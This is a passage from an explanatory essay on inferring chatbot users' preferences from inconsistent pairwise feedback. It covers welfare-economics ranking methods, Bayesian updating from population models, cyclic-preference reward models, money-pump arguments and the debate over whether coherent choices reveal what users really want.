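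Green and Hojman respond to this ambiguity by finding every set of selves that could explain the choices, then using these sets to bound how much better or worse off a change would make the person. The bounds may be wide. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that such models typically make no testable predictions unless the researcher limits the number of selves, even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves reach a decision.

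The idea is easier to apply when the analyst can observe what activates each ordering. Suppose a user consistently ranks three responses A, B, C under one wording of the question and B, A, C under another. Both orderings put A and B above C, so the analyst can keep that ranking and leave A and B unranked against each other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule gives this unanimous ranking if every menu appears under every condition and the choices under each condition follow an ordering. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the user really has several selves.

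### Why the methods disagree

| Method | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps preference | A, B, C, D, E | Three orderings, with A, B or C first |
| Never picked when available | Cycle, no best response | Cycle, no best response |
| Transitive core | B above C above D; A and E unranked | A, B and C unranked, all above D; D above E |
| Three selves deciding by majority | Same as the transitive core | Same as the transitive core |

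The swaps preference weighs the evidence, so several choices can outweigh one that conflicts with them. Under the other methods, a single choice or a single dissenting self can block a ranking. The difference doesn't matter when choices are consistent, but it can be large when one side has much more evidence.

In an example adapted from Apesteguia and Ballester, a user picks A over B nine times, B over C nine times and C over A once, then picks B from a menu of all three. The swaps preference is A, B, C, which requires two swaps across the 20 choices. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks C above A, because the user never picked A when C was available. It also ranks B above C and leaves A and B unranked, so B is the only response with nothing above it. The rule places A below C because of two choices, even though the other 18 support the ordering A, B, C.

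Which ordering is better depends on why the user picked C over A. If that choice was a slip, discounting it, as the swaps preference does, is correct. If A really is worse than C, the many comparisons of A with B and B with C shouldn't outweigh the only direct comparison of A with C.

### Whether the analyst needs a model of mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel's rule and the transitive core are "model-free", meaning that the analyst doesn't have to specify what caused the inconsistencies. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue for starting instead with a model of how people choose. For example, the user who rarely opens the "show more" link usually picks B. With a model of what the user noticed, an analyst could still infer that A is better than B, which would be impossible with any rule based only on the choices.

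However, the same choices could come from a user who sees both responses and prefers B 70% of the time. The analyst can't tell from the choices alone which model is right, so other evidence is needed, such as whether the user opened the link. An analyst who relied on the wrong model would overrule the user for no good reason. Bernheim and Rangel avoid basing welfare on explanations of behavior partly because such explanations are often hard to justify.

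Critics of the model-free approach, including Manzini and Mariotti, have also argued that Bernheim and Rangel's rule could leave too many options unranked. Bouacida and Martin tested this on two datasets. In the first, 102 students chose from every possible menu within two sets of four payment plans. Among the 54 whose choices contained cycles, Bernheim and Rangel's rule still ranked an average of 80% of the pairs, and the transitive core ranked 76%. The second dataset covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households, and every household's choices contained cycles. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranked an average of 99.2% of the pairs in this dataset, and the transitive core ranked 98.5%.

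These figures are less encouraging for chatbot feedback, which is sparser. The students made 11 choices for each set of four plans, including choices from larger menus. Even with a decade of household purchases, the grocery data didn't cover every menu, and Bernheim and Rangel's ranking contained cycles for 19% of the households, while the transitive core contained none. The study also measured how many options each method ruled out, not whether people were better off with the ones that remained.

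Caliari's experiment comes closer to testing that. Participants answered questions about delayed and risky payments, then reported their preferences over some of the options. Methods that make use of additional evidence matched the reported preferences significantly better than methods whose rankings become less detailed as evidence accumulates. This favors weighing evidence over letting one choice block a ranking, at least if people's reports are a good guide to what they want.

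A deeper criticism is that there may be no true ordering to recover. Thoma (2021) discusses the economist Robert Sugden's argument that most of behavioral welfare economics assumes a rational agent inside the person, with hidden preferences. Calling the swaps preference the user's "true" preference makes the same assumption. Bernheim and Rangel's interpretation of choice doesn't require it, but their rule often can't rank the responses when feedback is sparse.

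### Which method suits sparse feedback

For a user who has made a few dozen pairwise choices, the nearest ordering is usually the most useful starting point. It always gives at least one complete ranking, even when some pairs are missing, and a single misclick doesn't block most of the comparisons. If several orderings tie, the analyst can keep only the pairwise rankings they share. For User 2, this gives the same result as the transitive core.

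The method assumes that the user has one ordering and makes independent errors. If the user sees every pair many times, an error rate below 50% on each pair is enough to recover that ordering. If the user sees each pair only once, the error rates should also be roughly equal, or the ordering that contradicts the fewest choices may not be the most probable one. Suppose User 1 has a 40% error rate when comparing A with B, C or D, but only 20% when comparing A with E. An ordering that puts A last would then be slightly more probable than A, B, C, D, E, although it contradicts three choices instead of one.

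If the analyst can estimate a separate error rate e for each pair, each choice that an ordering contradicts should have a weight of ln((1 − e)/e), and the most probable ordering is the one with the lowest total weight. This could break User 2's tie. If the user's error rate is 30% for A versus C and 10% for the other pairs, the ordering A, B, C, D, E is nearly four times as probable as either of the other two. Estimating these rates for one user takes many repeats, so a developer would probably have to take them from a population model.

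None of this helps if the user has several orderings or a stable cycle. If the user has three purposes that each call for a different ordering, the nearest ordering might suit one and be wrong for the other two. If the software records the purpose, the analyst can find the nearest ordering for each purpose, though from fewer choices.

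## What a personalized system should do with each test result

The nearest ordering is a good guide for only some users. A system needs a different response to each of the other possible test results.

### A decision procedure

| Test result | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Answers follow position, wording or layout | Fix the interface, drop the affected choices and collect new ones |
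| 2. Too few comparisons, or a high error rate | Start from the population model and let the user's choices move it gradually |
| 3. Many answers reversed at about the same time and stayed reversed | Use the later choices, after asking the user about the change |
| 4. The ordering depends on the user's purpose | Keep a separate ordering for each purpose |
| 5. The same cycle keeps coming back | Vary the outputs or let the user choose |
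| 6. Choices about an attribute split evenly, whatever the purpose | Don't personalize that attribute |
| 7. None of these | Follow the nearest ordering |

The analyst should work down the table and act on the first row that fits, because problems near the top can look like those further down. For example, a user who changed their mind once can produce feedback with the same cycles as a user with a cyclic preference.

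The result can differ between attributes because a user may have firm views on length and none on tone. Few chatbot users will answer enough repeated comparisons to get past the second row, so how a system handles sparse data matters most.

### Starting from other users' preferences

Suppose 30% of users prefer long answers, the rest prefer short ones, and a new user picks the long answer twice. If the user's error rate is e, Bayes' rule gives

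P(prefers long) = 0.3(1 − e)² / (0.3(1 − e)² + 0.7e²)

If a user chooses the long answer both times, the probability that they prefer long answers is 87% at an error rate of 0.2 but only 49% at 0.4. At the higher rate, the system should still treat the user as slightly more likely to prefer short answers.

The odds that the user prefers long answers start at 3 to 7. Each choice of a long answer multiplies them by (1 − e)/e, which is 4 at an error rate of 0.2 and 1.5 at 0.4, and each choice of a short answer divides them by the same number. For the system to be 90% sure of the preference, the user must pick long three more times than short at the lower error rate, and eight more times at the higher one. If the developer considers the two error rates equally likely, two long choices raise the probability to 68%.

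The starting figure of 30% is the share of users who prefer long answers, not the share of recorded choices that favor them. At an error rate of 0.2, users as a whole would pick the long answer in 38% of comparisons. A developer who used 38% from the logs as the starting figure would get 91% instead of 87%.

This model also fails for a user who doesn't care about length. If the user picks long 11 times and short 9 times, the result is again 87% at an error rate of 0.2, because only the difference between the two counts matters. But a user with a real preference and that error rate would have only a 1% chance of choosing against it nine or more times in 20. The developer can fix this by adding a third group for indifferent users. If 30% of users prefer long answers, 50% prefer short ones, and 20% are indifferent and pick at random, the 11–9 split implies a 93% chance that the user is indifferent.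 The system can then leave length at its default.

Sometimes the population model is good enough. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that personalization can improve accuracy by at most the gap between the population model's accuracy and the user's own consistency. In a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each of five annotators 81 to 87% of the time. If those annotators had an error rate of 15%, any personalized model would be limited to about 85% accuracy, which would leave little room to improve on the majority's choice. The majority probably includes each annotator's own vote, which raises the match rate, so the real gap may be somewhat larger.

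Relying on population preferences harms unusual users the most. In another of the three datasets, one of eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A shared reward model performed poorly for that user, while a reward model trained only on that user's choices did much better. Sparse feedback isn't enough to train a separate model for each user, so the system should watch for a run of choices to which the population model assigns low probability and adapt faster when it finds one.

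### Fixing the interface and recording the purpose

When position affects a user's choices, the software can show important pairs in both orders and keep only the answers that agree. In the earlier example, A's score was 1 higher than B's and being on the left added 0.5. That user would pick A both times on 51% of pairs and B both times on 7%. The ratio between these is e², about 7.4, and it would be the same for any side bias because the bias cancels out. This method doubles the number of questions, and in this example it discards 42% of the pairs.

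Effects of wording and layout are harder to cancel because there may be no neutral version of either. A developer can at least word the question the same way every time and collect feedback in the same layout in which the system will use it.

For a user with several orderings, the simplest remedy is a button that lets them select their purpose, such as "quick answer" or "studying". Because this leaves fewer choices to learn from for each purpose, the developer can treat each purpose like a new user. The model for each purpose starts from the user's overall preferences, which start from the population model, and changes only as choices made for that purpose accumulate.

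Some differences in purpose are clear from the question. Puech and colleagues' algorithm uses a score for how well each teaching style suits the question, so a student's preferred style can vary between questions while the student's weights stay the same. If the purpose isn't clear from the question, only the user can supply it.

### Asking again

A system that can ask one more question should repeat the comparison most likely to change what it shows the user. For User 1, who followed the ordering A, B, C, D, E except for picking E over A, that is E against A, because it is part of every circular triad. With a 20% error rate, A has a 65% chance of being the user's favorite before the repeat. If the user now picks A over E, that chance rises to 73%. If the user picks E again, it falls to 45%, but A is still more likely than B, which has a 34% chance.

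User 2's only odd choice was C over A, which left A, B and C equally likely to be the favorite. If the user repeats that comparison and picks A, the chances become 60% for A, 24% for B and 15% for C. If the user picks C again, they become 47% for C, 40% for B and only 12% for A, so the system should next repeat B against C. Repeating D against E would barely help the system decide which response to show first.

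The system can also show users the contradiction and let them resolve it. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested this with choices between money lotteries. Participants first saw six standard rules of rational choice, including transitivity, illustrated with colored circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. For example, someone who accepted the transitivity rule and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. To check whether participants were simply accepting every rule, the researchers mixed in six opposite rules, such as one that turned the same two choices into C over A, and six meaningless ones.

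In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10% of the time, and 60% accepted all six standard rules. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

When a participant's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed the participant both the choices and the rule. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of each or leave the conflict alone. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in just over a third.

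Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data one rule at a time to see whether people revised choices that broke a standard rule more often than choices that broke an opposite rule. People did so for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a person's favorite among three options to remain the favorite when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the second result, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for the rule that a person who picks one option over another should always do so. Because so few people had accepted the opposite rules, the comparison for any single rule probably has little statistical power.

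*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports less favorable results from a follow-up with a modified design. Acceptance of the rules ranged from about 40% to above 80%. The paper concludes that about a quarter of participants broke a rule in a way that allowed a clear interpretation, and that nearly 70% of these violations were intentional.

These results suggest that a chatbot should show users the cycles in their choices without pushing for a correction. It could display the summary, the worked example and the derivation side by side, with the user's three choices marked. The user could then change a choice, say that the answer depends on their purpose, call the responses equally good or leave everything as it is. If the user picked the second or third option, the system could identify which row of the table applies. A forced correction would hide that information.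 The screen needs to show the full responses because people often fail to notice when a record misstates what they chose.

No one appears to have tested this with model responses. Lotteries have stated prizes and probabilities, so participants can work out why a choice was a mistake, but a user comparing two explanations may just pick whichever answer removes the warning.

### Representing a cycle or removing it

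A single circular triad is weak evidence of a cyclic preference. Suppose 5% of users have a stable cycle among three particular responses, the rest have an ordering, and everyone errs on 20% of comparisons. A user who produces one circular triad then has a 15% chance of having a stable cycle. That chance rises to 44% if the same cycle appears in two out of two rounds, and to 77% if it appears in three out of three. The 5% is an assumption, but a developer who thinks stable cycles are rare should wait for several repetitions before treating a cycle as a real preference.

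If a cycle persists, a single score per response can't represent it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can, using a theorem that any set of pairwise preferences splits in exactly one way into a ranking and a cyclic part. The model first converts each probability P to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). If a user picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 60%, the log-odds are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41.

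To find the ranking, the analyst averages each response's scores against all three responses, counting its score against itself as zero. This gives 0.33 for A, 0 for B and −0.33 for C. The ranking accounts for 0.33 of A's advantage over B, and the remaining 1.06 is cyclic. The same amount remains for B over C and for C over A. This user does rank the responses A, B, C, but C usually beats A because the cycle is stronger than the ranking.

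A general preference model learns cyclic patterns by giving each response a position in a space with an even number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the responses lie on a circle, and the score of one over another is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so with a scale factor of 1.6, each response has a score of 1.39 over the next, or an 80% chance of winning.

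But a fourth response, D, that beats all three can't be placed on the circle. It would need to be less than half a turn behind each of them, which is impossible when they are spread all the way around it. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions helps with some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which D still can't be placed. Their model therefore also gives each response an ordinary score. If D's score is 3 higher than the others', the cyclic part can reduce its advantage by at most 1.6, so D still wins at least 80% of the time.

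This combination improved results on a reward-model benchmark by 1.23% with one small language model as the base. This gain doesn't show that individuals have cyclic preferences, because the model takes no information about who is choosing, so its cycles may come from disagreement between people.

Once a model contains a cycle, "the best response" may not exist, so the system needs another goal. Nash learning treats the choice of output as a game. The system picks how often to show each response so that its worst expected result against any rival response is as good as possible:

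maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here π and π′ are the two sides' mixtures of responses. If a user picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time, a system that always shows A would lose to C 80% of the time. A system that shows each response a third of the time would win half of its comparisons against any rival, which is the most any system can guarantee.

The shares are equal only because the three preferences are equally strong. For the user whose rates were 80%, 80% and 60%, the solution is to show A and C each three-sevenths of the time and B one-seventh. C gets a large share despite ranking last because it is the only response that beats A. If one response beats every other, the solution is always to show that one.

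The guarantee concerns comparisons with a rival, which a user who sees only one response never makes. Such a user might be just as happy to get A every time and would find it more predictable. Random variation makes sense when the user likes variety or the system needs more evidence. Otherwise, the system can let the user choose between a summary, a worked example and a derivation each time.

The opposite approach is to filter out choices that don't fit a single ranking. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept 26 million of 40 million comparisons to train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula. One of their filters keeps a comparison only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified choices, and with either language model judges or their best current reward model. This filter doesn't look for cycles, but it removes at least one choice from every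 cycle because the first reward model gives each response a single score.

This worked well for a shared model. Liu and colleagues' largest model, with 8 billion parameters, ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks they used. In an earlier test, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons had brought almost no improvement. They also found that reversing the labels of discarded comparisons and adding them back helped, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

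The same filter would be harmful if applied to one user's feedback. A choice that disagrees with everyone else's preferences may be an error, but it may also be the only evidence of an unusual taste. A filter that kept only choices matching the majority would discard two-thirds of the feedback from the simulated user who agreed with the majority 33% of the time. Reversing the discarded labels would train the system to do the opposite of what this user wants. A developer can still use disagreement with the population to decide which comparisons to repeat.

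### What current methods assume and achieve

Most current methods try to learn as much as possible from few choices and don't test whether those choices are coherent. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each user's reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

The functions φ score a response y to a prompt x on qualities such as formality or length, and the model learns them from many users. A new user needs to supply only enough choices to estimate the weights λ. The system picks each pair of responses to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. With pairs picked this way, 15 choices worked as well as more than 40 choices between random pairs.

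With simulated users, the personalized responses beat the original model's in 77% of comparisons after five choices, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. In a study with 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues used 15 choices to learn each person's weights and 15 more to test them. The volunteers preferred the personalized response to the default one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57 to 77%).

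This is evidence that the method helps real people, but the comparison was with the default response, not with one personalized for someone else, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people like. The record also can't be used to test coherence, because the system shows new responses for each choice. Using three of the 15 choices to repeat earlier ones would give a rough warning of careless answers, though the system would learn slightly less about the user.

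Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) instead trains a language model to read a handful of a user's choices and tailor its responses to them. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) generated more than a million choices by simulated users to train the model. When a user's description was too vague to imply a clear preference, they added details until it did. They report that making the simulated users' preferences coherent was crucial for the method to work with real people. FSPO's responses beat unpersonalized ones 87% of the time with simulated users and 70% with real people.

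Random error could explain most of that gap. If people truly preferred the personalized response 87% of the time but had a 20% error rate, they would pick it in 72% of comparisons (0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.2). The two figures also cover different tasks, since the 87% includes movie reviews and explanations for different education levels, while the 70% is for open-ended questions. Still, a developer should expect a method's success rate to fall when it moves from simulated users to people, even if the method predicts both groups' preferences equally well.

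UserAlign, an algorithm by Pădurean and colleagues, is more vulnerable to this problem because it treats every answer as free of error. At a 20% error rate, a user has a 67% chance of making at least one error in five answers and an 89% chance in ten. One error is enough to eliminate the correct description of the user's taste. Pădurean and colleagues prove that a slower version, which allows for errors, finds a nearly optimal response with high probability, but the proof doesn't cover the faster version they recommend. A compromise would be to use the faster version to narrow the choice to two or three responses, then repeat the comparisons among those.

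Users don't always give feedback. COPE (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns from occasional comments and scores instead of pairwise choices. It trains the assistant to predict the score each user would give, and uses that prediction when the user gives no feedback. In a test on 256 user profiles from a benchmark, the average score after 51 interactions, with feedback on a quarter of them, was 4.58 out of 10, compared with 2.36 for the original model. Tripling the feedback raised the average only to 4.74.

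At the lowest rate, the system learned from about 13 real scores and 38 predicted ones per user. This works if the 13 are reliable. If a user's scores are mostly noise, the predictions will repeat that noise and make it look like additional evidence. A developer could reduce this risk by giving predicted scores less weight for users who answer repeated questions inconsistently.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the same three datasets. A reward model that combined each user's choices with everyone else's was the most accurate, beating separate models for each user by up to 6%. The weakest method, which gave a language model the user's three most relevant past choices, was barely better than guessing. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. For new users, a method trained to adapt quickly did nearly as well with 30 to 300 choices as separate models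 trained on about 100,000.

In the same study, fitting a reward model to individual users could lower its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The scores fell with the two datasets where personalization improved accuracy most, but hardly fell with the Reddit summaries. A developer can limit these losses by personalizing attributes such as length and tone while using the shared model to judge whether a response is safe and correct.

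Those two datasets consist of simulated choices, and Dong and colleagues list each simulated user's consistency as a perfect 1. For the Reddit annotators, they list a question mark because no annotator answered the same comparison twice. The method that adapted quickly to new users therefore did so on choices that contained no errors.

Language models that play users do make inconsistent choices, but not necessarily the same ones as people. In Puech and colleagues' study of simulated students, two authors read 204 comparisons and judged which answer each student would prefer. The language model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This shows that the model interprets a written profile about as well as a person does, but not whether real students who fit the profile would choose that way or how often they would reverse their own choices.

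### Whether a consistency score is worth keeping

A developer has reason not to store one consistency score per user and use it throughout the product. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people's supermarket purchases and their choices about risk in an experiment satisfied revealed preference tests. The two scores were uncorrelated. Scores from different experimental tasks had moderate correlations, and scores from different types of groceries or different periods had low to moderate ones. The paper suggests that consistency may be a set of separate skills. A user who is consistent about the length of answers may therefore be inconsistent about tone.

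Such scores also add little to predictions of what customers will do. PrefGraph's *Predicting Customer Spend and Engagement* starts with 13 ordinary measures, such as total spending and time since the last purchase, and adds 42 based on revealed preference. Across 11 datasets and 32 outcomes, the additions clearly helped predict only one, whether an Amazon customer would cut their spending by more than half. With them, the model ranked a customer who did so above one who didn't 78.9% of the time, up from 77.6%. An earlier PrefGraph analysis had found gains of 1 to 20%, but they disappeared under more careful testing.

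This is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The datasets record shopping and clicks, many customers had fewer than ten choices, and the analysts often had to guess which options a customer had seen. The outcome was also spending rather than how well a system predicts someone's preferences. The study of choices between kidney patients measured consistency and prediction accuracy on the same task, and its models were less accurate for people whose answers changed more often.

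A developer should therefore store an error rate for each attribute and kind of task, rather than one score for the whole person. This rate is the e in the calculation for long and short answers, and it determines how many choices the system needs before it departs from the population model. If a user repeats 9 of 10 choices about length, the system can adapt length quickly, but it should wait for repeated comparisons on tone before adapting tone as quickly.

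## Whether coherence makes a preference worth following

Consistency makes a user's choices easier to predict, but a system that can predict a choice may still lack a good reason to act on it. Coherence could be necessary for such a reason, so that a preference that forms part of a cycle deserves no weight, or sufficient, so that a system should follow any preference that passes the tests. The best-known argument that coherence is necessary is that people with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with.

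### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) starts with someone who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A). They prefer A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because each step up in rank matters more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. The dean charges them $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. They end up with the original offer and have lost $60.

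Someone who knew all three offers in advance would avoid this by stopping after the first swap and keeping C. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that also works on people who plan ahead. In chatbot terms, suppose a user has a summary (A) on the screen and prefers A to a worked example (B), B to a derivation (C), and C to A. Let A− be the same summary after a short, pointless wait. If the user prefers A to B by any margin, a short enough wait won't change that, so they also prefer A− to B. The user knows that the software will make these offers in order, stopping when they accept one:

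1. Swap A for A−.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The user would accept the third offer if they reached it, because they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so they would accept B, which they prefer to C. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, so they accept A−, which they prefer to B. The user has to wait for a summary they could have kept without waiting by refusing all three offers.

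The argument depends on several assumptions. One is that people should judge an offer only by what can still happen, not by what they turned down earlier. Another is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone into an irrational choice in even one possible situation.

### Does the argument apply to chatbot users?

The argument doesn't fail just because a chatbot user pays no money to switch answers, since Gustafsson allows the loss to be anything the person cares about, such as time. A better reply is that nobody makes these offers to chatbot users, and a user who has read both the summary and the derivation doesn't have to give one up to get the other.

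Gustafsson considers the likelihood of a money pump irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they happen to meet. The book also states that the argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. A developer deciding whether to follow a user's choices needs to know how likely those effects are, so even a sound money-pump argument would not be a reason to ignore the user.

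The argument also assumes that preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't apply to a user whose cycle comes from a misclick, a change of purpose or a change of mind. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, adds that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preferences. A user who ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C violates the usual transitivity condition without having such a cycle. In 2010, Gustafsson had proposed using lotteries to extend the argument to these cases.

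A person can avoid money pumps without having a preference ordering. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of someone who never exchanges what they already have. Nobody can pump money out of this person, but no single ordering explains their choices, because those choices depend on what they start with.

Even a real cycle casts doubt only on the preferences that form it. User 2 in the earlier example had a cycle among A, B and C but preferred all three to D and E. Ignoring all of this user's feedback would discard seven clear preferences because three others conflict.

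### Reasonable preferences that don't form an ordering

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reasonable person may be unable to rank some options. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments that found such gaps in people.

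If two options are tied, slightly improving one should make it the better one, but a gap can remain after a small improvement. An analyst could use this difference to test a user who splits evenly between responses A and B. The analyst would make an improved version of A that the user picks over the original 80% of the time. If A and B were tied, the user should also pick the improved version over B about 80% of the time. If the user still splits evenly, they probably have a gap. Distinguishing 80% from an even split takes about 15 comparisons.

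Gustafsson argues that gaps in preferences are irrational too. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against an orange, and still can't if the apple is slightly bruised. They might swap a good apple for the orange, then the orange for a bruised apple, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option they turned down earlier. This rule relies on past choices, which Gustafsson assumes a rational person ignores when judging an offer. The dispute therefore depends on whether a rational person may consider what they have already given up. It seems odd to forbid this, since having just given up a good apple is an obvious reason to refuse a bruised one.

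Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences. It is enough that someone could fill the gaps without creating a contradiction. For pairwise choices, this is the no-cycle test with ties left out of the graph, so a user whose preferences have gaps can still pass it.

They also accept that a single score per response can work for narrow tasks, such as math homework, where people are usually willing to trade correctness against length. A user may be able to rank explanations of compound interest consistently even if they can't rank two pieces of advice about emigrating.

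Preferences that depend on the alternatives can also be reasonable. In an example Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome and prefers Rome to mountaineering, but chooses mountaineering over staying home because staying would feel cowardly. An analyst who recorded only the three options would find a cycle. The cycle disappears if staying home out of cowardice counts as a different outcome from simply staying home. Similarly, a student might choose the derivation over the summary only because picking the summary would feel like avoiding the work.

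If every difference between outcomes counted, though, no choices could be inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Avoiding work might be such a difference, but a response's position on the screen would not. An analyst has to decide what it is reasonable to care about before calling a user incoherent, so coherence can't be the only standard for judging preferences.

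### Is there a rational agent underneath?

In economics, "preference purification" means trying to work out what someone would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues develop Sugden's objection that this approach assumes an "inner rational agent".

In an experiment on coffee mugs, people who received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug for a moment seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

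Someone trying to remove errors from a person's preferences might ask what that person would choose if they reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine someone with Joe's tastes but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still be unable to say which matters more. If so, he could pick whichever is displayed more prominently without making an error, so removing Joe's errors need not produce a ranking of cake and fruit.

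Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions these criticisms. In his version of the example, Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, which is evidence that he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that regret can depend on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these is the real him may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

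Hausman's approach works better when one judgment is clearly better informed than the other, as when a user changes their opinion of a response after discovering an error in it. It works less well when a student wants hints on Sunday and full solutions the night before a deadline.

The usual practical reply is that someone has to decide anyway. A cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, and Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that when preferences are unclear, defaults and framing inevitably influence what people choose. A chatbot likewise has to give some response, and its default style may influence what users come to expect.

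Infante and colleagues accept a modest version of this reply. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. They call this regularization, and the term also fits what the nearest ordering does for a chatbot user. It gives the system a default but no grounds for telling users what they "really" want or for resisting a later request. Unlike the patient, the user can also choose between several responses.

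### Coherent choices that mislead

Coherence isn't enough to make a preference worth following either, because consistency rules restrict how preferences fit together but not their content. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. A user's feedback could show a taste for bullet points as consistently as an objection to deception.

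Choices alone can't show which end of an ordering the user prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that someone who tries to satisfy their preferences can be indistinguishable from someone who tries to frustrate them. Suppose, for example, that a user thinks clicking a response removes it. Their choices could form a perfect ordering and stay the same when the comparisons were repeated or the responses changed position, but the system would learn the opposite of what they wanted. Asking the user to describe their favorite response would reveal the mistake.

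A user's answers can be perfectly consistent even if they read the question in a way the analyst didn't intend. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. To find out which meaning a user has in mind, the analyst can ask for an explanation, or show the same pairs again with narrower questions. For example, a user might choose the more helpful response in 15 pairs, then the more informative and the more comforting response in those same pairs. If their "helpful" choices match their "informative" choices in 14 pairs but their "comforting" choices in only seven, they probably read "helpful" as "informative".

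This works only if the responses differ in the right ways. If a user mentions failing an exam, for example, one response could explain how to retake it and another could offer sympathy. To compare groups of users, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether otherwise similar people from different groups respond differently to a particular question. Personalization may be appropriate if the groups want different things, but if they only read the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

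Suppose a user passes the test by picking the longer response in all 15 comparisons of six responses. These choices are not 15 separate pieces of evidence that the user cares about length, because a coherent user's choices all follow from one ordering of the six responses. A coin flipper would pick the longer response every time only once in 32,768 attempts, but a user whose ordering had nothing to do with length would match the order of length by chance once in 720 cases. A user who wants completeness would match it much more often if the longer responses are also more complete.

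To test whether a user prefers longer responses or more complete ones, the analyst can add filler to an incomplete response until it is longer than a complete one. If the user still picks the longer response, they are probably choosing by length, but the choice doesn't show why. They might enjoy long answers or use length as a quick sign of effort. The analyst could check whether the user reads to the end and can use the information afterward, then ask whether they want the system to keep writing at that length.

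*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if the only goal is to satisfy expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that shapes what they want. The preferences that the second system produces could still be coherent, as Bob's taste for conspiracy theories was in the earlier example.

People's preferences also adapt to what is available. A user who has only ever received long answers may prefer them for that reason. To check this, the analyst would need a record of the user's choices from before they used the system, or a trial period with a different style followed by another test. A user who still preferred long answers after the trial might do so because of the system, but would at least have tried an alternative.

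A coherent preference can still harm the user. A student may consistently prefer complete solutions to hints and learn less as a result. More comparisons would only confirm the preference. A better test is how well the student solves similar problems without help, ideally after receiving hints for some topics and full solutions for others. The result still wouldn't settle what to do, because the student may care more about finishing tonight than about learning the method.

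### Three views of what a system should follow

The main positions differ on how to treat both users whose preferences are coherent but may have been misread and users who have no preference ordering.

| What the system follows | User who always picks the longer answer | User whose choices show no ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, where they are coherent | Gives long answers | Keeps the default or offers several answers |
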